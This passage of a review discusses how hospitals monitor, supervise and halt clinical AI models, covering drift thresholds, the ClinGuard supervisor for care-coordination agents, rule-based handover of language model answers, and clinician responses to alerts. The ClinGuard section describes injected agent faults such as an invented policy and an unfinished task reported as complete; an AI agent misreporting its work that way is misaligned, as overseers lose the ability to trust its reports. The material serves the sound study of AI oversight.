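| Round | New batch of data | New model's sensitivity | Drift score | Decision on the new model | Alarm for the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.41 | Approve with closer monitoring | No |
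| 7 | Unaltered | 0.702 | 0.00 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Unaltered | 0.824 | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted values and labels | 0.428 | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

AEGIS approved the new model in round 8, which seems to break the framework's own rule. The model's sensitivity was 0.026 below the reference, a larger drop than the one that sent the previous model to clinical review. The thresholds also have a gap, so a drift score of 0.80 triggers neither closer monitoring nor an alarm. A graded response has more thresholds than a simple stop, so designers have more chances to make mistakes like these.

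The simulation tests the decision rules but provides little information about error rates or delays. It produced no alarms in six healthy rounds, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 40% per round. The alarm starts a safety report and does not switch off the current model, so someone still has to decide what to do. No clinicians took part in the test.

Afdideh and colleagues also applied AEGIS to software that outlines brain tumours on recorded scans. For that task they turned off the two middle decisions, because in their view a model is either good enough for planning treatment or it is not. They add that "approve with closer monitoring" may be wrong for a high-risk system that acts without a clinician.

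### Halting one action or lowering autonomy

Some newer software carries out tasks as well as giving advice. *ClinGuard*, by Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) at Duke University, is a framework for supervising AI agents that coordinate care, for example by finding a nursing facility for a patient leaving hospital. The agent proposes an action, such as sending a referral. A separate layer of fixed rules checks that each claim has a source, the required documents are present and a named person is responsible. The rules layer then approves the action, returns it for revision, or vetoes it and passes it to a person.

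ClinGuard also sets how much the agent may do alone. At level 0 the agent works in shadow mode, at level 1 a person must approve every action, and at level 2 the agent may carry out certain low-risk administrative tasks without approval. When problems appear, the framework lowers the level automatically.

The available response depends on the type of signal. A failed delivery, an overdue reply or a cluster of vetoes concerns particular actions, so it can halt an action already in progress. Drift in the inputs or a growing disparity between patient groups appears only across many patients. ClinGuard monitors these signals over longer periods with a CUSUM, and they can lower the agent's autonomy but cannot halt an action in progress. This division is sensible because a small shift in an average justifies having someone check the next hundred referrals but gives little reason to think that a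 particular one is wrong.

The rules also vary with the risk of the task. For urgent or irreversible actions, the designers accept more false stops in order to miss fewer faults. For low-risk paperwork, they prefer to request a revision rather than block. If staff override the rules too often, the designers plan to adjust the threshold in shadow mode and have clinicians review the change before it takes effect.

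ClinGuard has bench tests but no results from live care. Its kill switch acted in about a tenth of a millisecond, and its checks took less than 1% of the total transaction time, which was typically 24 to 28 seconds. Almost all of the delay after a handover would therefore come from the person, whose response time the tests did not measure.

The researchers also introduced five kinds of fault into proposals, including an invented policy and an unfinished task reported as complete. The check expected to catch each fault did so in 91.1% of 1,000 altered proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on recorded hospital data. Wu and colleagues point out that they derived these faults from the rules, so the figures do not measure how well ClinGuard would catch naturally occurring errors. No proposal reached approval in the tests, partly because the records lacked required forms,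 so the tests cannot show how often the framework would let a sound action through.

ClinGuard authorises no actions if it cannot verify its rules or write to its log. A failure of the supervisor would therefore halt every action, including sound ones, and the hospital would need staff who could do the work by hand. Duke plans a randomised trial that starts in shadow mode and then requires human approval for all actions outside the hospital.

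### Handing a language model's answers to a person

In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), who also worked on ClinGuard, measured how much a supervised language model depends on the handover. They placed 15 fixed rules between a model and its user. One rule blocks any action on the wrong patient's record. Others stop the model from recommending treatment directly to patients or from acting when it has flagged missing information. When an answer breaks a rule, the system can prompt the model to repair it up to twice. If that fails, the system withholds the answer.

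The researchers tested five models with and without the handover, on simulated cases and on cases derived from recorded patient data. With the handover, a message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced every withheld answer. Without it, the user received the original answer. The table shows the results for 200 simulated cases with the recommended repair procedure:

| Model | Rule violations without supervision | With handover | Supervised, no handover | Answers delivered with handover |
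|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

With the handover, all five models look about equally safe. But a hospital that used the weakest one for 1,000 answers a day would have to handle 485 withheld answers, compared with 15 for Sonnet 4.5. A model with a low violation rate can therefore still create a lot of work for clinicians. Without the handover, the violation rate depends mostly on whether the model can repair its answers. Qwen often produced output in the wrong format, which gave the repair step little usable input. When the rules could only block answers, not repair them, its violation rate without the handover was as high as 82%.

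The low rates with the handover are partly a result of the test's design, because a fixed message telling the user to consult someone contains no medical advice and so can hardly break a rule about it. No clinician received the withheld cases, and the study did not measure how long a human would take to answer or how often the answer would be right.

One emergency physician then reviewed 50 final outputs from a larger model on cases from three hospitals' records, without knowing what the rules had decided. The physician rated none of the 20 replacement messages as harmful but found that all of them lacked critical information. Of the 30 answers that the rules had allowed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. With one reviewer and 30 answers,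 the true share of allowed answers that are potentially harmful could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%.

On the full set of 2,935 cases, the same model had a violation rate of 0.0% with the handover. Both figures can be correct, because the rules check an answer's format, authority and evidence, not its medical reasoning. These five errors therefore don't count as missed faults. A clinician who sees that an answer has passed all the checks may still trust it too much. Checking for reasoning errors would need a different kind of monitor, perhaps another language model.

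### What the law asks of the person in charge

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The article doesn't require automatic stops, specify how quickly a person must react, or define a safe state. Switching off a sepsis score, for example, is safe only if the ward has a fallback ready.

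These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, so it probably applies to most software classed as a medical device.

In the US, decision support can escape regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. For software that does count as a device, Afdideh and colleagues describe the guidance on planned changes that the FDA completed in August 2025. It allows a manufacturer to specify in advance how it will update a model and which tests the update must pass. Changes within those limits then need no new submission. The EU AI Act has a similar provision. Afdideh and colleagues complain that both leave hospitals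 and manufacturers to decide which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, and where to set the thresholds.

### When nobody acts on the warning

A handover adds safety only if the person taking over responds usefully. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, define this as a tendency to favour an AI system's decisions over human ones. They warn that it may be worse when a radiologist is tired or a department is short of staff. A warning at 4 a.m. is therefore likely to reach someone who is slow to notice it and inclined to believe the system's score.

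People also learn to ignore frequent warnings. At h = 2, only about one warning in 20 is real. If staff ignore half of all warnings at random, and the running sum restarts from zero each time, the mean delay for a real fault doubles from 4.4 to 8.8 days. The yearly cost rises from 3.1 to 5.3 units, the same as for an automatic stop at h = 4. If they ignore three-quarters, the cost is almost twice that of the automatic stop.

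People who rely on automation may also become worse at taking over. Ong and colleagues describe the 2013 crash of an Asiana Airlines jet in San Francisco. The pilots had misconfigured the automatic throttle and trusted it to control the speed, so they failed to notice that the aircraft was flying too slowly. The researchers also cite a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. When they worked without the AI, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower. This problem matters for an automatic stop too, because clinicians may then have to rely on their unaided judgement. Ong and colleagues suggest having clinicians regularly work without AI, sometimes with no advance notice, as pilots practise in simulators.

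The best evidence on whether people respond to graded warnings comes from live care in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a language model that reviews clinicians' notes and decisions at Penda Health's clinics. The study shows what people do with red, yellow and green signals, but it does not test how they respond to faulty software, because here the software monitors the clinician. A green tick means no concern. The clinician may ignore a yellow bell but must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, though the final decision remains the clinician's.

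Penda set the thresholds by trial and error, mainly by giving the model examples of each alert colour. Missing vital signs always had to produce a red alert, because a diagnosis without them is unreliable. Red alerts for gaps in the patient's history were often reasonable but too common. Acting on all of them would have changed how clinicians worked too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics did not offer. In an early version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another review of unfinished notes, which produced a series of pointless pop-ups.

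Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. The final version checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on to the next. When many clinics started using it at once, responses slowed, and engineers had to bring the average time below three seconds. Penda later added the green tick because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming.

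The researchers randomly assigned half the clinicians at each clinic to see the alerts and ran the system in shadow mode for the others. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then improved the software's reliability, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. That share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

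Clinical errors followed a similar pattern. During the first month, clinicians with the alerts made 4.3% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the main period, they made 12.7% fewer treatment errors and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors, according to physicians who did not know which group each visit came from. The study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effects of faster software and more practice. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

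The colours were a rough guide to diagnostic errors, which reviewers found in 46% of visits that ended in red for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended in yellow and 21% of those that ended in green. Error rates for the choice of tests did not clearly differ by colour. After the coaching, one visit in five still ended in red, and the clinicians who had left the most red alerts unresolved began to leave more unresolved again towards the end.

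Korom and colleagues show that people can learn to respond to graded warnings, but Penda needed fast software, repeated adjustment and weekly coaching to achieve this. Of the designs described here, only Penda's has evidence of what clinicians did with the warnings in live care. Stanford's monitor, AEGIS, ClinGuard and the rule-based supervision of language models have been tested only on recorded or simulated cases, so how well people would respond to them is unknown.

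A hospital can also limit the harm from ignored warnings by adding an automatic stop. In the worked example, the same running sum could trigger a warning when it passes 2 and stop the score when it passes 4. With the seven readings from the new analyser, staff would get the warning on the fourth day and have three days to investigate before the stop on the seventh. If they ignored every warning, the stop would still come after a mean of 8.4 days, and the yearly cost would be at most 6.2 units, compared with 5.3 for the stop alone. If they acted on each warning at once and reset the sum after false ones, the cost would be close to 3.1.

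The reset is the weak point of this design. Staff could miss a fault of one standard deviation in a quick check, and if they then reset the sum to zero, they would postpone the automatic stop. The hospital could instead let them silence the warning without resetting the sum, and accept about one false stop a year.

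## When a fault begins and when a trip counts as false

All four approaches depend on knowing when a fault began, whether each trip was false, or both, and in live care often neither is known. A hospital that sets a fixed false-trip rate has to recognise false trips to check that rate. One that starts from the time to harm has to know when the fault began, because the delay is measured from that point. The cost calculation needs both, and staff who adjust a warning threshold have to know which warnings were wrong.

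The invented lactate fault and the real thyroid fault in Boston both began with a change that someone could date, but the onset times of the infusion set failures were estimates.

Whether a trip counts as false also depends on whether the monitor evaluates single answers or the whole model. Fang and colleagues could check each warning against the correct answer for that scan. But a faulty model still gets many answers right, so when an interlock stops a whole model, the trip has to be checked against whether the model itself was faulty.

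### Waiting for the outcome

If the true diagnosis arrives 30 days after the prediction, a performance monitor cannot detect a fault for the first 30 days. Without this delay, a CUSUM with h = 4 takes 8.4 days on average to detect a fault of one standard deviation. With it, detection takes about 38 days. Lowering the threshold to h = 2 shortens detection by only four days and adds about eight false trips a year.

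Some outcomes are known before the prediction window ends. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days and a patient returns on day 4, the hospital knows that day. A monitor that counts only early readmissions can start sooner, but it has fewer events to work with. Delays in collecting and reporting outcomes can also lengthen the wait. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used recorded data to study a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. When they simulated updating the model, they used data from the previous 60 days to allow for such delays.

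Monitors that use only the model's inputs or outputs avoid this wait, but they still need enough patients to detect a change. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested such monitors on 239,235 recorded chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. In one experiment, they replaced part of a sample with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected the change when they replaced 40% of the sample. If half the patients were men before, that raises the share of men from 50% to 70%. With 500 images, the monitor never detected the change, even when they replaced half the sample.

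The X-rays span five years and average about 131 a day, so collecting 4,000 takes about a month. A monitor that needs no outcomes may therefore detect this kind of change no faster than one that waits 30 days for them. A clinic with 20 X-rays a day would need more than six months to collect 4,000.

### Was the COVID-19 alarm false?

Kore and colleagues also tested the monitors on a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. Their model checked chest X-rays for 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, and used longer periods when too few patients came in. The model's average area under the ROC curve stayed fairly stable through the first wave. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. The experiment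 was retrospective, so it stopped no system and affected no patients.

Suppose an interlock had tripped on that signal. A statistician would count the trip as correct because the chart was meant to detect a departure from the earlier X-rays, and it did. A safety engineer would ask whether the change could injure someone. It probably could, since a model never trained on a disease may call an affected lung normal, so the engineer would count the trip as real unless the hospital could rule out that risk.

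A decision analyst would compare what happened to patients with what would have happened if the model had kept running. If the model's predictions were as good as before, the stop prevented nothing and the hospital should count it as a false trip. Designers who prefer warnings could say that the signal was correct but should have triggered a warning instead of a stop. Kore and colleagues similarly recommend re-evaluating the model when drift is detected.

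The stable performance figure is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. It averages over 14 findings, so a large drop in one of them barely changes it. Software extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such software too. They also warn that a fixed sampling plan can hide a real drop in performance. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital always checks 90 men and 10 women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the measured rate stays at 9.2%.

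### Separating harmful from harmless drift

Input monitors can respond strongly to changes that hardly affect the predictions. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives four examples from recorded data, including one on the readmission of patients with diabetes. Five standard monitors distinguished the old data from the new with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.9, but the model's accuracy fell by less than the limit the researchers had set for harm.

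That limit was about 4.8 percentage points, and it came from the number of test cases (1,280), not from a clinical judgement. With fewer cases the limit would be higher, so more changes would count as harmless. A loss of 4.8 points means 48 more wrong answers per 1,000 patients, which a hospital might well consider harmful.

One remedy is to monitor the model's outputs instead of its inputs, so that changes that don't affect the outputs cause no trip. Subasri and colleagues did this with recorded data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At two hospitals that had upgraded their troponin test, which measures heart damage, the monitor detected no shift. At a third, it detected changes in the number of tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and for D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). The model's area under the ROC curve then fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases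 and, after the BNP change, by 0.26 for those with nervous system diseases.

An interlock that tripped on the BNP and D-dimer changes would therefore have been right for some patients, even if the average for all patients had moved little. The size of these losses is uncertain because the researchers' error margins come from training the model five times and don't cover chance differences between patients. Among many subgroups, a few will also look worse by luck. The monitor's result also depended on the period compared. It detected no shift in the pooled pandemic data, but detected one in April 2020 when the researchers used 14-day windows.

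Outputs can also change for good reasons. If sicker patients arrive, a sound model should give higher scores. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that aims to avoid such trips. D3M creates many slightly different versions of the model, all consistent with the training data, and measures how strongly the most deviant version disagrees with the original on healthy data. It repeats the measurement on new patients and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high. The versions tend to agree where the training data determine the answer, so high disagreement suggests that the data leave the answer partly open for the new patients and that the model's errors are likely to increase.

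The researchers tested D3M on recorded hospital data with a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model was trained on patients from before 2018 and performed about as well in later years. D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, its performance fell. D3M detected the change, as did the other methods they tried.

Detection was less reliable with small samples. On heart disease data from several hospitals, where performance was known to fall, D3M detected the drop in 38% of tests with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. These rates varied widely between runs. The researchers allowed false alarms in up to 10% of checks on data where performance had not fallen. With one independent check a day, that would mean up to 36 false alarms a year.

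Other methods define harm more directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if it raises the model's expected loss too far above normal, and limits the chance of an alarm otherwise. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two more methods. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors. Prinster and colleagues let the monitor adapt to mild changes in the inputs, so that it reacts mainly to extreme changes and to changes in how inputs relate to outcomes.

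No method can detect every harmful change without outcome data. For example, if a new infection means that the same vital signs and laboratory results indicate more danger than before, the inputs and outputs still look normal, and every version of the model gives the same wrong answer.

The same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the data pipeline, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They reproduce the observed change on older data with known outcomes and measure its effect on the model. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the two sources separately generally gave better estimates of performance and of how much a repair would help.

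The hypothetical hospital could use this method when its patients' typical lactate level drops. Engineers would take last month's patients, whose diagnoses are known, and run the score twice, once on a healthier subset and once on all of them with lactate divided by nine. If the score works in the first test but fails in the second, the same drop in lactate can be harmless or harmful depending on its cause, and engineers can't tell whether the trip was false until they find that cause.

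### When a correct alert makes the model look wrong

Outcomes can mislead even when they arrive on time, because clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose the invented hospital judges its sepsis score by how many flagged patients develop septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure. The score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop shock without early antibiotics. Clinicians give early antibiotics to 80 of the 100, chosen regardless of how sick they are, and this prevents shock in three-quarters of the treated patients who would otherwise have developed it.

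| | Shadow mode | Alerts trusted | Score worse, alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Would develop shock if untreated | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Treated because of the alert | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Develop shock | 40 | 16 | 20 |

When clinicians trust the alerts, 8 of the treated patients and 8 of the untreated develop shock. The share of alerts that look correct falls from 40% to 16%, although the score is as good as before and acting on it has prevented 24 cases. A performance monitor would trip, and it would trip sooner the better the treatment works. In the last column, the score has a real fault and clinicians have stopped acting on it, yet the share rises from 16% to 20%, so the monitor would register an improvement.

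Counting only untreated patients, whose outcomes the alert did not change, gives the correct share who develop shock only if they were at the same risk as the treated patients. In the second column they were, and 8 of the 20 untreated patients develop shock, which gives the correct 40%. But clinicians usually treat the patients who worry them most. If 38 of the 40 patients at risk were among the 80 treated, only 2 of the other 20 would develop shock, and the share would be 10%.

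### Three ways to correct for treatment

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that monitoring only untreated patients can be valid if the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk (and, if included, other recorded factors), treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. The second is that any bias caused by clinicians using unrecorded information stays constant. In the example, the untreated patients' rate would always be 30 points too low, so a fall of five points among all flagged patients would still appear as a fall of five points.

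Their chart is a score-based CUSUM. In its simplest form, it adds the outcome minus the predicted risk for each untreated patient. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% adds 0.7 if the event occurs and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't. For a well-calibrated model, one whose predicted risks match the actual rates, these differences average zero. Statisticians call such a quantity a "score". The threshold comes from simulating outcomes for the same patients, assuming nothing has changed, and it adjusts as the mix of patients changes.

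Feng and colleagues set the chance of any false alarm during the whole monitoring period at 10%. In simulations with a fixed model, the actual rate was higher when few patients were available to start the chart, and approached 10% as their number grew. With models that developers kept retraining, it depended on the type of model and on how the chart measured the change:

| Retrained model | Change measured in risk | Change measured in log-odds |
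|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | about 10% | 16% |
| Boosted decision trees | 19% | 24% |

Some of these alarms may not have been false. The simulated patients had not changed, but the boosted trees' predictions did not stay perfectly calibrated between updates, so those alarms may have correctly detected a small error that the researchers had not intended.

Retraining also delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large simulated change. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs produced an alarm, because retraining often corrected the model first. Under a strict definition, the runs without an alarm are missed faults, although the remaining harm may have been slight.

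Clinicians' trust also affects the detection delay. When the change mainly affected high-risk patients and clinicians treated nearly all of them, the delay grew substantially, because few of the patients who could have revealed the fault were left untreated. The second assumption can also fail, for example if clinicians suspect a fault and start to rely more on unrecorded signs. In the worst simulated case, where this happened just as the fault began, the chance of detection fell by 30%.

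Feng and colleagues assumed that outcomes are known at once. For a 30-day outcome, the hospital would have to add the wait for that outcome to every detection delay.

The researchers also ran the chart on 2,434 recorded cases from a San Francisco hospital, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, but its running total had started to climb in May. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, exposure to the virus had affected many patients' health, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so there were several possible causes. If the fault began in May, the delay was about half a year. But May is an estimate from the same chart, and the researchers had allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the fault may have begun at another time or may not have existed.

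Another correction weights patients by their chance of treatment. In the example, each flagged patient had a 20% chance of being left untreated, so each untreated patient counts as five. The 8 cases of shock then count as 40, the right number for 100 patients. The method becomes unstable when nearly everyone gets treated, because an untreated patient who had only a 1% chance of being left untreated counts as 100, and that one patient can move the chart.

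*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six monitoring procedures for a simulated model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Clinicians respond to its predictions by booking some patients a follow-up appointment after five days. Some procedures weight the patients, and others check whether the predicted risks are over-confident, meaning more extreme than the actual rates, in any group of patients. Each procedure can use data from ordinary care or from patients whose follow-up the hospital has randomised.

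| Method | Data needed | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients only, at equal predicted risk | Ordinary care | Treatment unrelated to prognosis at that risk, or a constant bias |
| Weighted performance | Ordinary care, after a period spent learning who gets treated | All reasons for treatment on record; every patient could have had either option |
| Weighted performance | Randomised treatment | Every patient could have had either option |
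| Check for over-confidence | Ordinary care | All reasons for treatment on record |

The simulations covered 4,000 patients in sequence, with a change after the 500th and a 10% limit on the chance of a false alarm. A simple monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest when the change affected all patients but among the slowest in other settings. Part of its speed in the first case came from a drop in measured performance as soon as clinicians began to use the model, before there was any fault. An evaluator who measured only the delay after patient 500 would have credited the monitor for reacting to that earlier drop.

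The check for over-confidence was consistently the best of the corrected methods at detecting the change, but it is harder to interpret. An alarm may mean that the model has become worse or that it was never well calibrated for some small group. Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients who had an appointment and slowed it when the change affected those who had none. Because chance then decides whether some patients get an appointment, a hospital can randomise only where either choice is acceptable.

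### A procedure for judging trips

A hospital could judge trips more consistently by writing down what counts as a fault before the interlock goes live. For the sepsis score, a fault might be any input in the wrong unit, or a fall of more than five percentage points in the share of sepsis cases it finds, overall or in any of several named groups. The definition should also state which changes are harmless, such as a new analyser that gives equivalent results. The hospital would then know in advance whether a trip on a new disease like COVID-19 counts as false.

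People who know that an interlock tripped will tend to look for a reason. Reviewers should therefore judge a mixture of periods with and without trips, without being told which is which. The hospital would have to remove the trip from the records and fill the gap with scores from shadow mode. Reviewing periods without trips would also uncover missed faults. If reviewers checked 50 of 500 days without trips and found a fault on one, the best estimate would be ten faulty days among the 500, although the true number could be from one to about 50.

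Running the score in shadow mode after a trip also makes patients' outcomes a clearer test of whether the score was right, because clinicians are no longer treating patients in response to its alerts. The reviewers should wait for those outcomes.

The onset should be an interval, from when the system was last known to work to the first definite sign of the fault. If the change log for the lactate feed were missing, reviewers might place the onset between the last correct result at 01:30 and the dip at 04:00. The delay for a trip at 07:00 would then be between 3 and 5.5 hours. That would meet a 6-hour deadline and miss a 2-hour deadline, but reviewers could not tell whether it met a 4-hour deadline.

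Gradual faults also need a rule for how large the change must be before it counts as a fault. If the average reading drifts by 0.02 standard deviations a day and the interlock trips on day 40, the delay is 40 days when measured from the first change. It is 15 days if the fault is taken to begin on day 25, when the drift reaches half a standard deviation.

Some trips will remain undetermined, and the hospital should report the results twice, once counting all of them as false and once counting none. Suppose reviewers judge 20 trips over two years and find 6 real, 9 false and 5 undetermined. The hospital had between 4.5 and 7 false trips a year. If its limit was five a year, the hospital doesn't know whether it stayed within the limit. Leaving out the undetermined trips would give 4.5 a year and suggest that it did.

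### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about the interlock's purpose, which data cannot settle. A hospital has to choose whether the interlock should guard against changed inputs, worse predictions or injury to patients, and the same trip can be true for one purpose and false for another.

The remaining question is how often, and how soon, a change in the inputs leads to worse predictions. Several hospitals could study this by running input monitors in shadow mode, logging the date of every upgrade and change of practice, and collecting outcomes for all patients after each signal. Where ethical, they could also randomise whether clinicians see the model's prediction for a sample of patients, which would separate the model's errors from the effects of treatment. If most input changes led to worse predictions within weeks, a trip on inputs alone would usually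 be an early warning of a real fault. If few did, most such trips would be false for any hospital that cares only about predictions.

The study would need many signals, because if 3 of 30 input changes led to worse predictions, the true share could be from about 2% to 27%. Tests with injected faults can give exact onset times much sooner, but they cannot show how often harmful changes occur in ordinary care.

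## What false trips and late trips cost patients

A hospital that could label every trip correctly would still need to know how much harm a false trip does compared with a day of faulty advice. In the worked example, the best threshold was 3, 4 or 5, depending on that ratio. None of the studies below measured the ratio for an automatic shutdown of a clinical AI model. The closest evidence on false trips comes from ordering software that blocks a doctor's prescription, and the closest evidence on late trips comes from faults that continued until a person noticed them.

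### A randomised trial of a block on two drugs

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing so. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, in live care, of a message that blocked orders for the combination.

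The message said the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by stating on screen that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Because of these exceptions, the investigators called it a "nearly" hard stop.

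The trial began in August 2006 and was meant to last seven months. The investigators randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to the block or the usual phone call. In the phone-call group, they counted the orders that would have set off the block. The main outcome was whether the clinician did not reorder the same drug within ten minutes.

| | Block | Usual phone call |
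|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the group | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who set off an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

Clinicians reordered after 43% of alerts with the block and 86% without it. After adjustment for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

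The investigators checked for unintended effects every month and found four patients in the block group whose treatment had been delayed or omitted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, was not prescribed it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The university's ethics board considered this serious enough to end the trial early. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

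### How bad were the four delays?

Accounts of the trial differ on whether it harmed anyone. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four patients came to harm. Brian Strom, who led the trial, said that the block "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. Both can be right, because the patients went without drugs they needed, but their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Four patients are also too few to show that such delays are safe. Even if half of all such delays led to a complication, all four patients would escape one about 6% of the time.

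The four cases are 2% of the 194 alerts but 8% of the 52 patients. The share of patients is more useful because each patient set off nearly four alerts on average. With so few patients, though, the true share could be from about 2% to 19%.

Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of the 194 alerts. At the control group's rate they would have dropped about 26, so the block stopped roughly 85 more orders, or 21 for each of the four patients whose treatment was delayed or missed. That ratio may overstate the benefit, because many of those orders were repeated attempts for the same patient, and a patient who takes both drugs does not necessarily bleed. If the block kept 25 patients from taking the combination, and one of them would otherwise have bled seriously, it prevented one serious bleed but delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the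 benefits outweighed the harms, and that finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

The main outcome also hid the problem, because the trial counted it as the desired response if a clinician gave up on a drug for ten minutes, even when the patient needed the drug. The delays lasted up to three days, and the investigators found them because they were looking for them. A hospital that counted only reorders would have missed the delays and seen good results.

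The two drugs were being combined, so the rule worked as designed, but a hospital that cares about injuries would count these four blocks as false trips. The trial shows that false trips can cause patients to miss treatment as well as take up staff time, which is a reason for a higher threshold.

Giving clinicians a better way past the stop might have worked better than making the rule less sensitive. The message told them what to do if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic but gave no such instruction for warfarin, and two of the four patients received warfarin late. An interlock on an AI model takes away advice, but clinicians can still order whatever they think the patient needs. Each patient therefore probably loses less, though a single trip affects every patient on the ward.

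### Hard stops in other hospitals

In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (2018), Powers, Shiffman and colleagues use "hard stop" for an alert that either prevents an action altogether or requires a third party to override it. A soft stop lets the clinician continue after acknowledging the alert or giving a reason.

A systematic review covered 32 articles, and most of the studies that measured care or patients' health found an improvement. Four studies compared hard and soft stops directly, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. The hard stop worked better in three of them, and the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. No study compared how often the two types led to adverse events. Hospitals therefore have fair evidence that a hard stop changes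 what clinicians do but almost none on how its mistakes harm patients, and they need both to set a threshold.

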